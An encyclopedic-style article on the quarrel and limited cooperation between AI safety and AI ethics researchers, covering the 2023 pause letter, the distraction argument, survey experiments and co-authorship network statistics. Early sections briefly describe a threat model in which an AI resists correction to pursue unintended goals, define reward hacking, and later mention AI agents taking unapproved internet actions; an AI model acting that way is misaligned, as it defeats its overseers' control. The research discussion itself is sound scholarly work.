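# Cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers on shared projects

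## The two research communities and their public quarrel

The fields of AI safety and AI ethics both study the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Ethics researchers study the harms that AI causes to people and societies, especially unfairness, lack of accountability and concentrated power. Their technical work overlaps. For example, research into how a language model arrives at its answers helps explain both when it discriminates and when it misleads. Yet members of the two fields have attacked each other's priorities in public for years, while a smaller number have written papers, designed tests and backed laws together.

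The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are slightly misleading, because they distinguish two groups of researchers with separate histories more than two subjects. People who worry about human extinction usually do so on ethical grounds, and people who study biased hiring software want that software to be safe.

### Origins, methods, venues and funders

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both asked what would happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Their central concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential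 Risk*, describe two routes to such an outcome. In the first, an AI system becomes a means of mass killing through an accident or malicious use, for instance by designing a pathogen. In the second, which takes up more of the literature, builders fail to specify exactly what they want, so the system pursues a goal they did not intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls plenty of resources, so it resists correction, and its builders cannot stop it if it is much more capable than they are.

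In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned these worries into an engineering agenda of five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing the task), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard to check), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Safety researchers now mostly use benchmarks, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures), and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings).

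AI ethics has its roots in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Many of its researchers call the field FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served and which older inequalities entered the system through its data. A typical product of ethics research is an audit such as *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers across groups of people. Ethics researchers also use participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to shape it, and they often write about law and institutions.

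Ethics researchers publish at the FAccT conference (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and at AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Safety researchers favour the large machine learning conferences, preprints, company reports and web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One newer association, IASEAI, has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name, but Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still puts the topics in separate tracks.

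The two communities also have different funders. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has shaped AI safety and pays for much of it. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a funder of causes central to the movement. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have backed ethics organisations. In August 2023 Ford awarded $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Unequal funding is itself an obstacle to joint work.

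Some people belong to both communities. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have written about both the social harms of language models and how to align those models with human values. Kasirzadeh has also published on existential risk, distinguishing a single decisive catastrophe from one that accumulates from smaller harms. Such researchers are a minority. By Roytburg and Miller's count, more than four in five co-authorship ties stay inside one community.

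### What counts as a cross-community project

A cross-community project has a concrete product, such as a paper, test, report, bill or public letter, produced or signed by named people with a record of work on each side. Two groups that lobby separately for the same rule do not have such a project, even if they win, because they did not have to agree on anything with each other. Citing the other side's research does not count either, nor does a conference that hosts the two communities in different rooms.

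Swoboda and colleagues' paper is a plausible small case of cooperation between the two communities. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wrote it with university philosophers, some of whom work on the ethics of AI. Whether it counts depends on those co-authors' records, and requiring names lets anyone check them.

### The quarrel from 2022 to 2026

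In August 2022 Vox described the two groups as camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". The ethics side complained that people working on alignment, the branch of safety that tries to get AI systems to do what their builders want, ignored present problems in favour of future ones that might never arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and himself close to the AI safety field, partly agreed, writing that some people in long-term AI policy ignore or play down the immediate harms.

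Hostility also came from alignment researchers. According to Vox, many of them regarded much of the "ethics" work at leading AI companies as glorified public relations that let a company profess concern and avoid embarrassment without changing the direction of development. Vox supported the charge with surveys in which most AI ethics experts did not expect the top companies to change their practices. The surveys are weak evidence, since a researcher can doubt that a company will change and still be trying to change it. Ethics researchers answered that they wanted to do more but corporate culture stopped them. Meredith Whittaker, formerly of Google, had joked in 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke but needed clearance from PR, legal and the Department of Defense before telling it. Gebru had left Google the same year after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Some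 alignment researchers also made the public relations charge against others in their own field.

The dispute reached a much larger audience in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four researchers did not welcome the citation. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

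On 31 March the paper's authors published a joint reply through DAIR (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed these two years earlier, but they objected to the letter's framing. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the systems themselves. They traced this framing to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They also complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

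Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the moratorium proposed in a 2023 open letter as evidence that the communities share a critique of unrestrained AI. DAIR's reply to the letter complicates that reading without refuting it. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected to the letter's reasons and omissions, but they did not argue that companies should keep training at full speed.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres moved the argument from priorities to motives. They criticised what they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping beliefs and movements, popular in Silicon Valley, concern improving human beings, settling space and reasoning about the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a research summary from DAIR (Jaiswal, 2025), reports their argument that the drive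 to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the tradition's discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. According to the summary, they propose building systems with a clearly defined scope instead.

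Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the label is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it accelerated, yet both assume that AI will decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that the disagreement is about whether AI might kill everyone within thirty years, not about longtermism. Such a risk would deserve attention on any ordinary moral view, and longtermism does not justify the concern if AI will not kill everyone in that time.

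Brennan is right that the ancestry of an idea is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But ancestry does affect whether prospective partners trust the word "safety", and anyone recruiting for a joint project will meet that distrust. Brennan also criticizes Torres for supporting a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. This is the most interesting fact in the essay for cooperation, because Torres and Yudkowsky want much the same halt, though each objects to the other's reasons.

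A smaller clash came in 2025, when the political scientist Emma Hoes announced a study showing that warnings about existential risk from AI do not distract people from present harms. Safety advocates had good reason to welcome the result, but in her post Hoes called those warnings "sci-fi doom". A commentary on LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, accepted her finding but called her wording "beyond obnoxious".

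By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents took unapproved actions on the internet, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown, and a Defense Department post had contrasted "Americanism" with effective altruism. Texas Public Radio reported that the ethics camp was still arguing that society should attend to harms AI is already causing, and that some of its members described talk of a future superintelligence as a distraction from those harms.

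### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk draws money and concern away from harms already happening. It is older than ChatGPT: Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, find a version of it in a 2016 comment in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial gave it wide circulation. Swoboda and colleagues collected the versions in the press and rebuilt them as a formal argument:

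1. Discourse about existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If the discourse has these effects, it distracts from addressing real harms that AI causes today.

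These premises imply that talk of existential risk distracts from addressing real harms. The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear of AI equally well, and Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the fear produced the funding. They concede that executives are prominent, and that executives who push self-regulation could well draw attention away from present harms. They attribute this prominence to wealth and power that the executives already had, and note that tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. The claim that companies steer the conversation towards the future also has a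 counterexample in Google, whose chief executive publicly called biased output from its image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. On legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also cite the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and concern about one danger of a technology can spread to its other dangers. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Uuk's employer organised the pause letter, which is relevant background but no reason to dismiss the reasoning. The legislative evidence is also narrow, covering only one governor and one administration in 2023 and 2024. And some resources are fixed. At the British government's AI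 Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, while one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international summit naturally takes up global dangers, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. This explains the agenda, but it doesn't show that no other subjects were crowded out.

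They concede that some models of present harm favour cleaning bias and toxicity out of training data, while some models of existential risk imply that such cleaning achieves little. This disagreement matters more for people working together than for the public debate, because two researchers who share one budget would have to choose whether to spend it on cleaning.

Roytburg and Miller give a version of the argument without the claims about executives and hype. In this version, talent, funding and attention are finite, and existential risk takes a share of them. That leaves less for the people whom AI harms now, often members of marginalised communities, whose claims have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. They call the result "deferred justice". This argument depends on where the share comes from. Money for existential risk might otherwise have gone to fairness work,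 or it might never have gone to AI at all.

The argument also depends on the probability of extinction from AI, which it seldom states. Any attention to extinction is wasted if the risk is a fantasy, but it is not a "distraction" if the chance is a few per cent. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a scholarly response to the *Nature* editorial, summarises in its title the principle that the larger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves serious attention. Evidence about budgets or public opinion cannot settle this part of the disagreement.

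### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the part of the argument that concerns the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through Prolific, a commercial survey panel, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

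Each participant in a treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

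The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the P value adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The unadjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
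| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. If the distraction argument held among the public, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but only one did. In Study 2, the rated impact of immediate harms dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. In Study 3, which was larger, the same rating rose slightly, by an amount well within chance. Across the groups in Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable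 of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Two other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Daniel Friedrich surveyed students for a four-week course project in 2023 and found that making AI safety more salient raised their support for solving ethics problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when a message deals with jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, existential risk never held the public's attention firmly enough to divert it from other issues.

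These results do not address much of the distraction argument. A participant can rate every danger at nine out of ten, but a foundation that gives a grant to one applicant has less for the next, and a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on runaway AI does not spend it on welfare algorithms. An ethics researcher who has lost a grant to a safety institute can therefore accept the results and still object to the loss. Hoes and Gilardi measured responses immediately after participants read five headlines once, not the effect of months of coverage, and they surveyed members of the public, not funders, legislators or editors. Finding no consistent effect also does not prove that there is none. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

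### The complaint that ethics recommendations are too vague

Engineers complain that AI ethics researchers criticise whole social systems and make recommendations that are often hard to turn into a change in a model's architecture or training. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be correct and still leave a practitioner with no idea what to build differently. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. They treat it and the distraction argument as the two tensions that limit collaboration, and they take no side on either.

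One reply is that the complaint is wrong about the intended audience. The "Stochastic Parrots" response to the pause letter addressed regulators and companies, and called for rules that make synthetic media recognisable, oblige companies to document and disclose training data and model architectures, and hold builders accountable for what their products put out. Legislators could draft these rules and inspectors could check compliance with many of them, though none is a training technique. Fairness researchers have also produced plenty of formal work. Roytburg and Miller borrow mathematics from the ethics side when they propose a benchmark on which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and satisfy group fairness constraints, which are numerical limits on how differently it may treat groups of people.

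Part of the complaint still holds. The same authors wrote that migrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers should have a say in decisions about AI, but gave no procedure for giving them one. Participatory design offers some procedures, but someone still has to choose the participants and decide what happens when they disagree with the engineers.

Safety advocates are open to the same charge. Mitchell, an ethics researcher, first objected to how the pause letter would be implemented, saying nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Swoboda and colleagues found loose terms on both sides. Buolamwini, criticising the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without marking the boundaries between these harms. Yoshua Bengio, among the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, appears to use "catastrophic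 risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

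## How often the two communities work together

Two statistical studies of publications measured contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, which can't be judged from their public disputes. Roytburg and Miller recorded who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how each field's papers treat the other field. Both studies found little contact, but several of their main figures measure something narrower than they seem to.

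### Labelling papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three are the specialist venues FAccT, AIES and SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning). They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

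One study scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Papers with a score of 1 were labeled "pure safety", those with a score of 0 "pure ethics", and those in between "mixed". Authors were scored the same way, based on all their papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
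| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

The author network covers only the 4,564 people in the last row, because including the many authors with a single paper would make it too sparse to analyse.

Keywords are only a rough guide to which community a researcher belongs to. Because "explainability" is on the safety list, a FATE researcher who studies how banks explain refused loans can be classified as a safety author. Likewise, a safety researcher who writes about regulation can be classified as an ethics author, because "AI governance" is on the ethics list. A single stray term is enough for a paper to be classified as mixed. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model was used only to remove irrelevant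 papers, so the safety-or-ethics score depends on keywords alone.

The large mixed group fits the argument in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, that opinions about AI are too varied for a two-camp model. The paper also argues that the image of two camps makes people trust each other less. Half of the authors with a second paper have used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests that they may belong to both, but the keywords are too loose to prove it.

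### A network of six people

A small example network shows how the measures work. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety, and Dev, Eva and Finn work on ethics. Within each trio, every pair has written a paper together. Cara has also written one with Dev, which brings the total to seven ties.

Homophily is the share of ties that link members of the same group. Here it is six out of seven, or 86%. Within each group the share is lower, at three out of four, or 75%, because the one tie between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher is counted in both groups' totals.

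The shortest path between two people is the route with the fewest ties. Ana's shortest path to Eva has three ties and runs through Cara and Dev. Of the nine pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, one pair is directly tied, four are two ties apart, and four are three ties apart. Cara is on all these paths, and the two trios would lose all contact if she left the field.

Some homophily and some reliance on connecting researchers would appear in any network. A researcher can find out how much by shuffling the group labels while keeping the ties the same. If Ben and Eva swap labels, homophily drops to 29%, because only two of the seven ties link members of the same group. But Cara is still on six of the nine cross-group paths, because she has more co-authors than most. Her position is evidence of a divide only to the extent that she is on more cross-group paths than she would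 be with shuffled labels.

### The 83.1% figure

Roytburg and Miller report an overall homophily of 83.1% among authors. Of the collaborations that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. They interpret the overall result to mean that over four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of these authors are mixed.

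Their definition of homophily mentions only safety–safety and ethics–ethics ties, but their figures show that they did not treat mixed authors as a third group. If every author belongs to one side or the other, the group figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics imply an overall figure of 83.1%, which they report. About 47% of ties then join two safety authors, 36% join two ethics authors, and 17% join one of each. A third group with its own ties would change this calculation, but it matches all ten sets of homophily figures in their results to within a tenth of a percentage point.

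The calculation also cannot have left out the mixed authors. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have a joint paper, because its keywords would count towards both their scores and make at least one of them mixed. Without mixed authors, no collaboration would cross between the two fields and homophily would be 100%. The calculation must therefore have assigned each mixed author to one field, presumably the one that supplied more of their keywords. This means the 83.1% is the share of collaborations between authors who lean towards the same field, not between specialists who work only in that field.

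The separation is still large. If two groups of these sizes picked co-authors at random, about 51% of their ties would stay inside a group. Roytburg and Miller also compared the real network with shuffled and rewired versions, and found in both cases that chance was very unlikely to explain the separation (p well below 0.01).

But part of the effect comes from the labelling. Co-authors share the keywords of every paper they write together, so each joint paper makes their labels more similar. Two people who have written the same two papers automatically get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so comparing the real network with shuffled ones overstates the effect. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other. It would probably give a figure below 83.1%, but how far below is unknown.

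The papers are less separated than their authors. In a second network, where two papers have a tie if they share an author, homophily is 71.2%. Only 46.5% of safety papers' ties are with other safety papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to the few people who publish in both fields, since an author who writes a safety paper with one team and an ethics paper with another connects the two papers, even if the teams never meet.

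### The role of a few connecting authors

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind that claim counts authors, so "papers" appears to be a mistake. It gives the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics authors that pass through the authors with the most co-authors. The study compares the results with two artificial networks, one in which the safety and ethics labels are random and one in which everyone keeps the same number of ties but to random people.

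| Share of cross-group shortest paths | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The figure for the top 5% is 88.1%, compared with 86.4% when the labels are shuffled. Nearly all of this concentration arises because AI research has some very prolific co-authors, and many paths run through them regardless of label. The excess over shuffled labels is statistically significant, but it is only 1.7 percentage points for the top 5% and 5.1 for the top 1%.

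Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the communities extremely fragile, but their table does not support this. They report that the share of paths through the top 1% falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, and they write that connectivity decays far faster than in the artificial networks. Yet the share falls to zero in both artificial networks too. For the top 5%, removing 200 authors lowers the share by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 in the network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired ties. A smaller share of paths through the hubs also does not necessarily mean fewer paths, and the table does not show how many pairs of researchers lose contact altogether.

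The homophily figures are better evidence that connecting authors matter. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of ties that cross between the fields fell from 16.9% to 9.3%. These 400 authors, fewer than one in ten in the network, have far more than their share of the cross-field ties. That is a good reason to approach them first when recruiting for a joint project, and to worry about what happens to the project if one of them leaves.

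Distances in the co-authorship network suggest a modest divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-group pairs are connected, against the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if authors were labelled at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to a given ethics colleague. The cross-group figure is 2.4 points below the average of the two within-group figures at five steps, and the gap is no longer statistically significant at seven. The communities are most separate among direct co-authors and co-authors of co-authors, and beyond that they largely share the same network.

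### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 3,555 papers, roughly half on AI safety and half on AI ethics. They drew the safety papers from 35 laboratories and research organisations and from individual authors. They used a language model to rate each paper on two four-point scales, and chose an even number of points so that the model could not default to a middle rating in unclear cases.

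| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses it as a field | Stays within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics from both as technical ingredients, or merely acknowledges the other's concerns |
| 3 | Makes its positions, or the tension between the fields, a major thread | Argues that the concerns of the two fields are connected |
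| 4 | Makes them the central topic | Builds a joint problem definition, method or proposal |

A score of 3 or 4 counts as high on either scale, engagement or integration, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. A paper that scores low on both shows disengagement. High integration with low engagement is compartmentalised coexistence, in which a paper includes the concerns of both fields but doesn't mention their disagreement. High scores on both scales indicate critical bridging, in which researchers work on a shared problem and openly state what remains in dispute. High engagement with low integration is radical confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give as one example the 2022 argument by Deborah Raji and colleagues that fears of losing control of AI are based on the assumption that AI systems work better than many deployed systems do.

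Nineteen papers had no full text online, which left 3,536. Of these, 95.4% showed disengagement. The other 163 divide as follows, with each percentage taken from all the papers in that field:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |

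All three differences between the fields are statistically significant, though the difference in bridging only barely is (p = 0.035). Ethics papers are more than four times as likely to confront safety as safety papers are to confront ethics, and safety papers are about twice as likely to place ethical concerns alongside their own. This matches the public dispute, in which ethics researchers have more often rejected the other side's framing.

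Safety papers bridge the two fields more often than ethics papers do, mostly because they are more likely to mention the other field. About 40% of safety papers refer to ethics, while 25% of ethics papers refer to safety. Among papers that refer to the other field, bridging is about equally common, at 5.4% for safety and 4.8% for ethics. Ethics papers in this group are still more likely to be confrontational, at 5.5% compared with 0.9% for safety papers.

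Papers that engage with the other field do so over values. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and about 25% with reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgements what people want. Each topic appears in only about 10% of disengaged papers. In a typical bridging paper, researchers take a safety technique such as reward modelling and ask whose values the system should learn. In confrontation papers, they take up the same topics to dispute that people's conflicting values can be combined into one target. A fifth of disengaged papers are about robustness against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontation papers are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five openings for joint work, based on the agreements and disagreements among these 163 papers.

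### How far to trust the 95.4%

The scales count a paper as "disengaged" when it doesn't discuss the other field, which doesn't show deliberate avoidance. Many of these papers had no reason to discuss it, since the safety corpus includes a good deal of general machine learning. For example, one paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite from that corpus, as work on badly chosen training settings, is about learning rates in reinforcement learning, so its omission of the ethics literature wasn't a slight. A more informative measure would count only papers whose subject gave them a reason to discuss the other field. The disengaged share of those would presumably be lower.

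The ratings are also uncertain. To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 random ones from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own rating if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Because they had seen the model's reasons by then, the first pair of figures is a better measure of how well two independent raters would agree.

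The sample of 100 is small for a group of about 3,370 disengaged papers. Each error in it would represent about 34 papers in the whole corpus, more than the total number of confrontation papers. The three rare modes are certainly rare, but it is much less clear whether they make up 3% of the literature or 8%, and their order could change.

There are faint signs that the two fields are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of safety and ethics papers by turning each paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They found that the two sets of papers grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making all scientific prose more uniform.

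### Contact that neither study records

Co-authorship is the closer of the two measures to cooperation, because co-authors have to agree on a text. But a tie between a "safety" and an "ethics" author may join two people from the same laboratory who have never thought of themselves as belonging to different camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how papers treat the other field, and one person can write a bridging paper alone. They also instructed the model not to count using the other field's methods or topics as engagement by itself. If a mixed team built a good test for both bias and jailbreaks but didn't mention the quarrel, its paper would score 1 for engagement. It would count as disengaged unless it also linked the two problems as concerns of the two fields. The 95.4% counted as disengaged could therefore include some of the most practical cooperation.

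Both studies cover little work outside academic papers. Roytburg and Miller used conference proceedings and left out journals, company reports and preprints, where much safety research appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they miss discussion on social media and safety forums and did not study funding or lobbying, which they think may be the main causes of confrontation. Neither study records who drafted a bill together, who signed the same letter, or who called a critic before publishing. Bristow and colleagues give a reason to expect more agreement in private than in print. People may keep quiet about agreeing with the other side because each believes that nobody else in their own community does.

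Raji's record shows that a paper's mode says little about whom its authors will work with. The 2022 paper she co-wrote is an example of radical confrontation. She also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by Bengio, which Roytburg and Miller cite as a product of the two communities' isolation from each other.

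## Deciding whether to cooperate and on what

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together, and they do not necessarily need to. Those considering a joint project first have to decide whether they would lose something by cooperating, and then find a problem they can work on without resolving their disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more bridging between the two fields, but they concede that confrontation or mutual neglect may be better in some circumstances.

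### The case for staying apart

The two fields look for harm in different places and with different methods, so one may notice what the other has overlooked, provided that they haven't already agreed on what to look for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give this as a reason that connecting the communities may be undesirable, since a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry. Stix and Maas, who made an early proposal for cooperation in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), also call diversity generally good for a science.

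But a single joint project leaves nearly all of this diversity in place, since each field has thousands of other papers. Separation also leads researchers to reinvent tools that the other field already has, and neither field may take up problems that span both. The argument from diversity is much stronger against a permanent merger, such as one conference with one set of reviewers, than against a single paper.

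Joint work can also dilute a critique, because a joint text contains only what every signatory will accept. Suppose an ethics researcher thinks that a company should not build a certain system at all, while her partner thinks that the company should build it carefully. Both can sign a demand for better documentation, but that text leaves out her stronger objection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that bridging might dilute meaningful governance of AI in some contexts, though they don't say which. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors avoided the problem in 2023 by publishing their own statement, which included both their agreement with the pause letter and their objections to it.

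Researchers who sign a narrow joint statement can still publish stronger views elsewhere, but a legislator who reads only the joint statement may conclude that documentation is all ethics researchers want. Diluting their views is therefore a greater danger in a policy statement than in a technical result, because a model's 30% failure rate on a test is the same whoever signs the paper.

A third objection is that cooperation can become co-optation, where one side uses the other's name or language to gain legitimacy without changing its own practice. A safety laboratory could add a well-known fairness researcher as an author on a paper, mention bias in the introduction and keep training its models as before. Gebru and Torres come closest to making this objection, since they criticise how the language of "safety" is used, and an ethics researcher's signature would make it easier to use it that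 way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the danger is mainly that the two fields will coexist in separate compartments.

Co-optation is easiest when a partner gains the other side's signature and has to do nothing in return. It is harder if the project obliges the partner to change a test, release data or delay a product. An ethics researcher can ask a prospective partner what they will do differently because of the project, and decline if the answer is nothing. Safety researchers should ask the same question, since an ethics group could use the urgency of catastrophic risk to promote a programme it had already planned.

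The best argument for open confrontation is that it exposes assumptions that partners would be tempted to leave alone. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, it can reveal which evidence a field treats as authoritative, who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and how money influences both. When Raji and her colleagues argued in 2022 that fears of losing control assume that AI systems work, they challenged a premise that a safety co-author might have wanted to soften. But confrontation can also turn into personal insults, which make people less likely to consider the argument that accompanies them. Some critics attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety, and some safety advocates dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers".

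Researchers can also confront each other and still cooperate, as Raji's work on both the 2022 paper and Bengio's report shows. Her example supports keeping critics independent enough to speak out, but it doesn't support refusing every joint project.

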